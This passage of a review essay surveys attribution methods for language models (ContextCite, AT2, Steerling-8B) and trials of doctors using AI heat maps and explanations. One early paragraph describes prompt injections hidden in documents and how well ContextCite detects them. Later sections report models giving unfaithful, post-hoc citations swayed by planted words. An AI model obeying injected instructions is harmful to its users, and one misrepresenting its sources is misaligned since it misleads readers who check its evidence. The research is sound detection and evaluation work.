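Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three uses for the scores. The first was to check answers. They gave Llama-3-8B the top sources for its own answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model was much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones with only these sources than when it reread the whole text.

The second was to have the model answer again from the top sources alone, which improved its answers on both sets of questions tested. This probably helps because the model sometimes finds the right sentence but misreads it among many irrelevant ones. If the model relied on the wrong sentence, removing the other sources can't help, because the top sources are the ones behind the original answer.

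The third was to catch prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the chatbot's response. A hidden instruction that works is a cause of the response, so it should get a high score even though it isn't evidence for anything. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90% of successful handwritten attacks and 85% of attacks that an algorithm had optimized against Phi-3-mini. It also ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 attacks of a different optimized kind on Llama-3-8B. The first two percentages are rough because each comes from only about 20 attacks.

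Most of the misses were attacks with a small effect. In one, a hidden instruction in an article about a Japanese pool player told the model to mention 10-ball, a variant of the game. The response added this false detail but otherwise followed the article, and ContextCite ranked the instruction below some of the genuine sentences. In another, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York State. ContextCite traced the refusal mainly to a genuine sentence about the death of a Vietnam War protester, and the model refused even without the attack.

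### AT2: predicting ablations from attention

ContextCite runs new ablations for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, which needs less computation because it learns only once how a model's attention weights relate to the effects of ablation.

Attention weights are often unreliable as explanations, but some attention heads are more informative than others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report on an American football game and wrote that a kicker had scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 therefore gives each head its own coefficient:

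score of source s = Σ over layers ℓ and heads h of θₗₕ · aₗₕ(s)

Here aₗₕ(s) is the attention from head h in layer ℓ to the source while the model generates the statement, and the coefficient θₗₕ is that head's weight. To find the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples and chose the values whose predictions correlated best with the measured logits.

This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, explaining a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite takes 32 runs per response, so the training saves computation overall after about 2,000 responses.

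AT2 performed about as well as using many ablations to fit a new surrogate model to each response, and consistently better than averaged attention or gradients. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. The researchers also used AT2 to trace a model's final answer to the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

These results suggest that attention weights can be a good guide to a model's behaviour if someone first calibrates them against ablations. But AT2 can't be better than the ablations it learns to predict, and ablations have a serious weakness.

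### When the model already knows the answer

Language models memorize many facts during training. If a model has memorized a fact, deleting the sentence that states it changes little, so a true and relevant source can get a score near zero.

This is the same problem of redundant evidence as in the bird function, f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2). Here x1 stands for a sentence in the documents and x2 for the model's memory. Either is enough for the answer. If both were sentences, random ablations would sometimes remove both, and a plain linear fit to the four possible results would give each a weight of ½. But ContextCite can't remove the model's memory by deleting text, so x2 is always 1. It can therefore measure only f(1, 1) = 1 and f(0, 1) = 1, and it gives the sentence a weight of 0.

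Copies within the documents cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose four sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough. A given copy then matters only when the other three are missing, which happens in one ablation out of eight. A linear fit to the probabilities would give each copy ⅛ of the total effect, so the four scores would add up to only half of it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few ablations to check how well the surrogate model predicts them. This check could reveal a poor fit caused by copies, but not that the model answered from memory, because removing sentences would then change nothing and a surrogate that predicts no change would always be right.

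A score near zero can therefore mean that a sentence is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it. The score is faithful as a prediction of what would happen without the sentence, but it will mislead a reader who is looking for the evidence for a statement and skips everything with a low score.

Trinh and colleagues studied this by controlling what the model knew. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. On multiple-choice questions given without any accompanying text, the training raised Llama's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers then assembled a text from six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents the model had not seen in this training.

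They first compared how each method ranked the six passages for the original model and for the trained copy. Their measure of agreement gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings. The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56 across the three models. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest scores were barely better than chance.

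Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful ranking should stay the same, because a passage that contributes to the answer still contributes after the model has learned its content. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to show which passages contain useful knowledge. But if they are meant to show which passages caused the answer, the ranking should change, because the trained copy depends less on the three passages it has already learned.

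The second test measured how well the scores could be used to distinguish familiar passages from new ones. The researchers gave each method a rule for labeling passages from its scores, roughly by treating low-scoring passages as familiar. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the test used only questions that the trained copy could answer without reading anything. No passage, familiar or new, was necessary for those questions, so methods based on deletion had little information for telling the two kinds apart.

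### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

If the documents and the model's memory agree, it is hard to tell which one the model used. To separate the two, Abbas and colleagues found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the retrieved passages and the model's answer, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had followed the passages if it gave the false number and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

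The tests covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama. The share also depended on how plausible the false date was. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when the gap was more than a century. In about a quarter of the records for the largest Qwen model, the answer included the date in the passage, the true date and an objection to the source.

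The researchers then asked whether attribution methods could identify which answers came from memory without editing the facts. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The best methods averaged 0.79 over the six models. They compared the model's predictions for the disputed date with and without the passages, which shows whether the model already knew the date. But a model can know a date and still take its answer from the passage. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original date unaided for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. A tool that flagged the suspicious claims would therefore raise many false alarms, with at best 45% of its flags correct.

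Editing the facts shows only which source determines the answer when the two conflict. In ordinary use, the sources usually agree, and both may contribute to the answer.

### Citations written by the model

Readers can't identify answers from a model's memory by looking for missing citations. In the four larger models Abbas and colleagues tested, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

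Checking whether the passages supported the claim didn't help either. A model trained to judge whether one text implies another had an average AUROC of 0.514. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it wrote. That may be true in ordinary use, but in this experiment they had removed the original date from all the passages. None of the 7-billion-parameter model's 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed date. At least part of the failure must be that the checker failed to detect a wrong date.

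*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model produces an answer first and then looks for a document to cite. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) The paper tests Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to answer with citations. Cohere's template has the model predict which documents are relevant, predict which ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write it again with citations.

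The researchers copied a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another document and asked the question again. The added words are not evidence for the statement. Yet when the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

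Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a comparison missing from the original, a run with no words planted. The comparison matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after planting, and 100% of the time without it, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen documents that it cited. A raw rate like the 55% for Command R+ is therefore hard to interpret.

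The relevant but uncited documents had a comparison rate of zero, so their citations were due to the planted words. These documents received 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

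The test shows how often a few matching words can change a citation. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the test doesn't quite show that, because the citations that didn't change may also be unfaithful. A model that answered from memory and then picked the best match would have kept citing the article about Ledger.

The study also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

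Experiments on a model's internal workings support the idea that word matching can determine its citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones made the model add a citation. An early step detected that the same name, "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. That signal then passed through many attention heads and other components in the middle layers.

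The internal values at the answer were not among the most decisive for the citation, as they should have been if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the process that adds the citation can run in parallel to the one that produces the answer. Their evidence comes from one model and mostly from one-fact questions, and longer answers might work differently.

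### Asking a model to mark its evidence

A user can also ask a chatbot which words it relied on. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested such answers in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They asked a model to classify a text and then to list the words it needed to do so. They replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and gave the text to the same model in a new conversation, so that it couldn't see its earlier answer. If the model answered "unknown", they counted the list as faithful.

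They tested two other kinds of explanation in similar ways. In one, the model blacked out the important words itself, and in the other, it edited the text so that its answer would change. For example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a degree in biology. When asked for a small edit that would reverse the decision, it changed the degree to computer science. It then accepted the edited résumé in a new conversation.

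The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model listed words faithfully for simple stories and for judging whether one text implies another, but not for film reviews, the only task where its edits were reliable. On film reviews, Mistral 7B was the best at listing words and Falcon 40B at blacking them out. These models all date from 2023, so their strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to current chatbots.

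Redundant evidence may explain some of the failures. In the simple stories, only about two words matter, so a short list can contain them all. But a film review may express the same opinion in every paragraph. If a model lists three words that it actually used, the remaining words will still reveal the opinion, so the list will fail the test. Blacking out the entire text would pass, although Madsen and colleagues did not see models do this.

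A model can pass the test without any insight into its own workings. The researchers note that a model would give consistent answers if it imitated people well enough, both when classifying a text and when explaining the classification. They suggested training models on one kind of explanation and testing whether the others improve too. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes up the question of training and relies mainly on the same kind of test.

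## Steerling-8B: a language model trained with words missing

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are interpretable in themselves instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. A short list of rules, for example, can be both the model and its explanation. Any explanation simpler than a neural network must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network everywhere would be the network itself.

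The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Rudin replied that the difference is often small when the data is a table with meaningful columns. The objection is more serious for language models, because nobody has written a short list of rules that can generate conversation.

The company Guide Labs has tried to meet it with a language model called Steerling-8B. Julius Adebayo, the company's co-founder and chief executive, led the 2018 experiments with scrambled weights. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, first published in 2024, he writes that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer and understand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's alternative.

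Steerling-8B is a large neural network, and nobody can read it like a list of rules. Its developers designed its training around three questions: which input words mattered, which concepts contributed to the output, and which training texts resemble that output. They say their guarantee covers only these questions and doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable.

### Agreement and validity

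Madsen and colleagues reduce faithfulness to two conditions. The first, agreement, means that the attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input, to within a stated tolerance ξ:

|actual change in logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Suppose the scores imply that masking "dull" will lower the logit for "negative" by 3, and it actually falls by 2.8. The error is 0.2, which is acceptable if the tolerance is 0.5. The prediction must come from the scores alone, before anyone runs the model on the altered text.

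The second condition, validity, is that training prepared the model for such changes. This rules out the out-of-distribution problem, in which the logit falls only because the altered input is unfamiliar to the model. Scores could predict such a fall perfectly and still mislead people about the word's role.

Gradients can fail the agreement condition because they describe only tiny changes. SHAP and other ablation methods can fail the validity condition if their baseline is unlike the model's training data.

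Meeting the second condition doesn't guarantee the first, because evidence can still be redundant. Suppose that training for the bird function, min(1, x1 + x2), included pictures without the beak, without the wing and without either. Every removal is now valid. Both scores must be 0 to predict the single removals correctly, but then they wrongly predict that removing both features will change nothing. The best compromise is a score of ⅓ for each feature, which makes the prediction wrong by ⅓ for all three removals.

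### Filling in the gaps

Most chatbots learn to predict the next token from all the tokens before it, so their training text has no gaps. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring missing tokens:

1. Choose a masking rate t between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token in a training text with a mask token with probability t.
3. Adjust the weights to make the original tokens more probable at the masked positions.

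The third step minimizes

average over masked positions i of −log p(xᵢ | the text with gaps)

where xᵢ is the original token. To write a response, the model starts with a block of 64 mask tokens, fills in the position where its top prediction is most probable, and repeats this until the block is complete. Then it starts the next block.

Steerling-8B has therefore learned to treat a mask token as a missing word. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Andreas Madsen et al., 2024) had already proposed masking words during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Guide Labs masked words from the start of training.

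The company also had to preserve it while teaching the model to follow instructions. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, masked only the chatbot's final reply at this stage. Guide Labs also masked the user's messages, because input highlights have to score the words in them.

Too much masking hurt the model's performance, however. During the main training run, the typical masking rate rose from 20% to 80%, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. The developers blamed the heavy masking and spread the rates evenly between 0% and 100% in the next stage. In a short comparison on the same data, MMLU accuracy was 41.6% with evenly spread rates and 28.0% with rates around 80%.

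### Scoring the input words

Steerling-8B's input highlights come from integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline, so the path runs from the mask token's vector to the actual word's vector. The mask token is a well-motivated baseline, since any position could be masked during training. But training covered only the two ends of the path, because each position held either a real token or a mask, never a blend such as 40% "dull" and 60% mask. This contradicts Madsen and colleagues' claim that they trained the model on every state along the path.

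It is also unclear whether the scores satisfy agreement, because the published formula doesn't specify whether the software moves words one at a time or all together. If it moves one word at a time and leaves the others in place, each score approaches the effect of masking that word, and two redundant words can both get 0. If it moves all the words together, redundant words share the credit, but their scores no longer predict the effect of masking just one of them.

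The paper illustrates the input scores with an example, but its four interpretability metrics all concern concepts. The case for the input scores therefore rests on the argument about training. To test the scores directly, one could mask words one at a time and in groups, and compare the changes in the logit with the scores. Such tests should be more meaningful on Steerling-8B than on an ordinary chatbot, because Steerling-8B was trained with masked words, but that doesn't show how well the scores would do.

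### An exact sum of concepts

For the second question, Guide Labs needed training text with labeled concepts. It built an automated system, Atlas, which used a language model to tag 44 million passages. Atlas then grouped the tags and named the groups, producing a library of 33,732 concepts, such as academic and commercial publishing. A smaller model then labeled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages.

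Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before it computes its logits. This layer splits the model's internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and u is a weighted sum for about 101,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever those two sums leave out. The final step is linear, so the logit for a word y is also a sum:

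logit(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

W_y is the vector of output weights for y. The first two terms split further into one number for each concept. For example, a logit of 10 for "goal" might consist of 3 from football, 1 from other named concepts, 4 from unlabeled concepts and 2 from the remainder.

These contributions add up exactly to the total, but they would do so with any concept vectors, because the remainder is defined as h − k − u. If the layer had given football 0, the remainder would have been 5 and the total still 10. The sum also describes only the model's last step, so it doesn't explain why the earlier layers activated football.

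Training therefore has to push the model to use the concepts. The developers randomly removed the remainder during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model couldn't depend on it. They then measured how much of the output went through concepts:

(|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The average was 0.89 for the final chatbot. This figure counts unlabeled concepts as well as named ones, so in the "goal" example it would be 0.8, although named concepts supply only 0.4 of the logit.

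A concept can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically correct, but a reader would misunderstand it. To check the names, they showed people lists of words characteristic of each concept. People rated Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or lower, on a scale starting at 1. This is good evidence that the names fit the labeled text, but the study covered only 34 concepts and didn't test what the trained model stores under each name.

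For the third question, about training data, the software finds passages whose vectors are similar to the output's. The researchers state that this shows similarity, not cause, so a passage can match an answer without having influenced it.

### The cost in accuracy

Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, 4% of them in the concept layer. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens, 1.2 trillion in the main run and 150 billion in the next stage. The table compares its average test scores, in percent, with those of models of similar size.

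| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction training, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as within about 10% of the other models' average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap is much wider after instruction training, when the other models average 45.4. All of these models are far weaker than the best current ones.

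These comparisons can't isolate how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models differ in their data and much else. The researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They report that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. The largest of these models used less than half a percent of Steerling-8B's computing power, so the claim about large models is an extrapolation. However, a fit to the small models predicted Steerling-8B's error fairly closely (2.61 predicted, 2.72 actual).

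The experiments measured how the concept layer affects performance, but not the effect of masked training, which the input scores require. LLaDA, which also learned by filling gaps, did slightly better than Llama 3 as a base model, so masked training need not seriously hurt performance. When the researchers removed the remainder ε altogether, all of the output went through concepts, but performance fell so much that they kept the remainder.

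### Changing the concepts

Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presented the model as the first interpretable one that could trace any token to its context, to human concepts and to training data. In a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic objected that training the concepts to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts didn't affect its decisions. Part of this objection fails because a named concept's contribution is arithmetically part of the logit. But the unlabeled concepts and the remainder could still have most of the influence on the model's decisions, and the 0.89 figure doesn't rule that out.

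One way to find out is to change the concepts. Guide Labs used steering, which adds a concept's vector to the model's internal values to push the text toward that concept. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. They attributed this to a lack of validity, because training had never included such additions. After a short training run that did include them, a combined score for relevance and fluency rose from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2. The finished base model scored 1.15, close to the 1.16 that an earlier version scored when the researchers described the concept in the prompt instead of steering.

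Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran an independent test on medical cases. Steerling-8B flagged only 51 of 144 cases that doctors considered hazardous. The researchers then replaced the activations of 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard, using cases written by a physician. Their main result came from setting the activations to zero:

| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
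|---|---|---|
| Associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The hazard concepts worked no better than random ones. Basu and colleagues infer that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's output, partly because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. But that leaves about 27 of the 33,732 concepts active, and the design uses at most 32 named concepts at a time, so the developers intended the share to be this low. A more worrying result is that the hazard concepts were hardly more active in the cases the model caught than in those it missed.

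The experiment did not test the input highlights, which could be accurate even if the concepts are poor controls. The researchers also chose concepts by how active they were, not by their exact contributions to the output, so it is unknown whether those contributions would have helped find the cause of the missed hazards.

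## Doctors shown an AI's highlights

About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. A post-hoc heat map on a scan is meant to show what the network relied on, which may not be the disease, but a radiologist can easily assume that it marks the disease. Some researchers have measured how often the highlighted areas match the disease, and others have tested whether doctors make better decisions when they see highlights.

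### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven kinds of heat map with reference outlines that two radiologists drew by hand. Three other radiologists drew their own outlines, to show how closely experts agree. The heat maps came from networks that detect ten findings on chest X-rays, including fluid around the lungs, lung lesions, and support devices such as tubes.

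Software turned each heat map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. The main measure, overlap, was the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the map marks 200, of which 60 lie on the lesion, the overlap is 60/240 = 0.25. The second measure, the hit rate, was how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the reference outline.

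Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but it still averaged 24.0% below the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29.4% below on hit rate. Results varied widely between findings. Its overlap was 76.2% worse than theirs for lung lesions, but 128.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

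In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) set four requirements for a medical heat map. It should mark the abnormality and change when someone scrambles the network's weights. It should also be similar for two separately trained networks of the same design (repeatability) and for networks of different designs (reproducibility). Each of the eight methods they tested failed at least one requirement. They recommend locating abnormalities with networks trained for that task.

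The last two requirements are debatable. If a scan contains redundant evidence of a disease, two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of it, and faithful maps should then differ. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found low agreement between maps for glaucoma, an eye disease. For two of its four network designs, the median correlation between maps from separately trained copies was generally between 0 and 0.25. Low repeatability is still awkward for doctors, because a software update could move the highlight on a scan without changing the diagnosis.

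### The model's mistake or the map's

When a heat map doesn't highlight the lesion, the map may misrepresent what the network relied on, or the network may have relied on something else, as the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag.

The chest X-ray network detected support devices very accurately, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on a device only 35.5% of the time. The network may have relied on something that often accompanies a device, such as the look of X-rays taken at the bedside of very ill patients. Or it may have used the device itself, and Grad-CAM marked the wrong place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* acknowledges that its overlap scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

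Some of the error clearly comes from the maps. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so its outlines were often much too big, and it tended to merge separate spots into one. It would have trouble outlining a thin tube even if the network's answer depended only on the tube.

The network also seems to be at fault sometimes. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* studied a network that outlines lesions on MRI scans. Among 47 patients, more of the attribution fell inside the lesion when the network's outline was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.405. We would expect this if the maps were at least partly faithful and spread out when the network located the lesion poorly. But a large, distinct lesion could improve both the outline and the map, so the correlation doesn't prove that the maps are faithful. Covering the lesion and running the network again would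 be a more direct test, although redundant evidence and the unfamiliar look of the altered scan would complicate the result.

Asking doctors whether the maps look right doesn't establish whether they can be trusted either. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the ratings can't show whether its maps look different when it is wrong. Even among these, the clinicians noticed that 9% of the maps marked image artifacts.

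### What a map adds to the AI's answer

A doctor who sees a heat map usually sees the AI's answer too, so a trial has to separate the effects of the two. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about a quarter less time. The improvement could have come from the maps, from seeing the same images a second time, or from any hint the maps gave about the AI's answer. A third reading, with the answer but no map, would have helped separate these explanations.

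*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a trial with that extra step. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The last gain is about seven more correct readings out of 875, which could easily be chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

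The SmoothGrad maps may have failed to help because they were unfaithful. Unfaithfulness is a less likely explanation for a similar result in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). The model in that study estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound picture with parts of its training pictures and weighting the similarities. The explanation came from this calculation, not from a post-hoc method. It showed the four most important matches, with heat maps, and these matches accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

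Nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor each estimated the fetus's age by eye in 65 pictures, three times, at least a day apart. The task was unfamiliar because they would normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. The improvement from adding the explanation wasn't statistically significant.

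The effect varied widely among the ten people. With explanations, six became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. The person who improved most went from agreeing with the model on 49% of the pictures to agreeing on 98%. Another, whose agreement fell from 97% to 69%, became 4.4 days less accurate and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

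The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so following it more closely was nearly always a good idea. An explanation could therefore improve someone's estimates just by persuading them to follow the model, without helping them judge when it was wrong. Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which they define as moving towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than one's own first guess, and not moving towards it when it is further away. Explanations raised this from 65.8% to 69.2%, a difference that could again be due to chance.

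Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more, but nothing the researchers asked about beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, the study could only have detected a very strong predictor.

The explanations didn't increase trust in the model, and if anything they lowered it. One sonographer complained that the heat maps and boxes often had nothing to do with the picture. By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists were more trusting and more confident when the AI explained its answer with words and marked regions than when it gave the answer alone. That system imitated the way dermatologists explain a diagnosis. Sonographers work with measurements and anatomical landmarks, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect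 that the explanations put some of them off because they didn't match their usual reasoning.

A heat map may also make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps. The article reports that the radiologists followed wrong advice uncomfortably often. The group included two radiologists from each of three experience levels, which is too few to show how much this depends on experience.

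### Bleeding in the brain

A trial of head CT scans produced a more favourable result. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 people from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull (*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 2024). Each read the same 50 cases in three sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were novices (medical trainees and doctors from other specialties), and that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

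Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with reading unaided. A reader who would be right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time with it. The figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and it leaves out the cases where the advice was wrong. But Gaube and colleagues found that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on the more difficult scans with bleeding, though it didn't make reading faster.

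Unlike a gradient map, these annotations mark where the bleeding is supposed to be, so a doctor can look there and check. They don't show which pixels an AI used to reach its prediction. If a network detected bleeding from a shortcut, an outline around the blood would still be useful to the doctor, but it wouldn't reflect how the network detected the bleeding.

The trial's main finding was that rejecting correct advice did more damage than following wrong advice. This may be partly because the AI was 80% accurate, so the 50 cases gave readers 40 chances to reject correct advice and only 10 to follow wrong advice. A reader who rejected 15% of the correct advice and followed 40% of the wrong advice would make six mistakes of the first kind and four of the second. Under-reliance can therefore cause more mistakes even among readers who are much worse at resisting wrong advice than at accepting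 correct advice. A less accurate AI would shift the balance toward mistakes from following wrong advice.

*Calibrating Reliance* reports the same pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRIs, spinal X-rays and heart recordings. The participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The AI's advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than accepting bad advice.

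An earlier experiment with annotated X-rays, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, also found a benefit, mainly for doctors who weren't radiologists. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could show that annotations make people accept good advice, but not whether they would have accepted bad advice just as readily.

### Written reasons and skin cancer

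Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about 10 of them.

Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, some saw similar photographs with the same label, and some read an explanation written by GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI language model that can process images. The table shows how much each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

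| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The heat map made little difference in either case. The written explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and the extra harm they caused was statistically significant.

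The last column looks good for written explanations only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare answer, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy, the net effect is

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

This is +2.9 points at the study's accuracy of 83%, zero at about 58%, and negative below that. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI, but they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

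The written explanations also have a problem with faithfulness, because GPT-4V wrote them after a separate network had made the diagnosis. They describe what could justify the answer rather than what the network used. In one case, the network mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so the reason sounded sensible to someone who didn't know that harmless moles can be irregular too. Xu and colleagues note that their prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

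### How resistant were the doctors?

The same researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. The doctors saw photographs of many skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a title that contrasted the effects on clinicians and lay people, as Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* shows.

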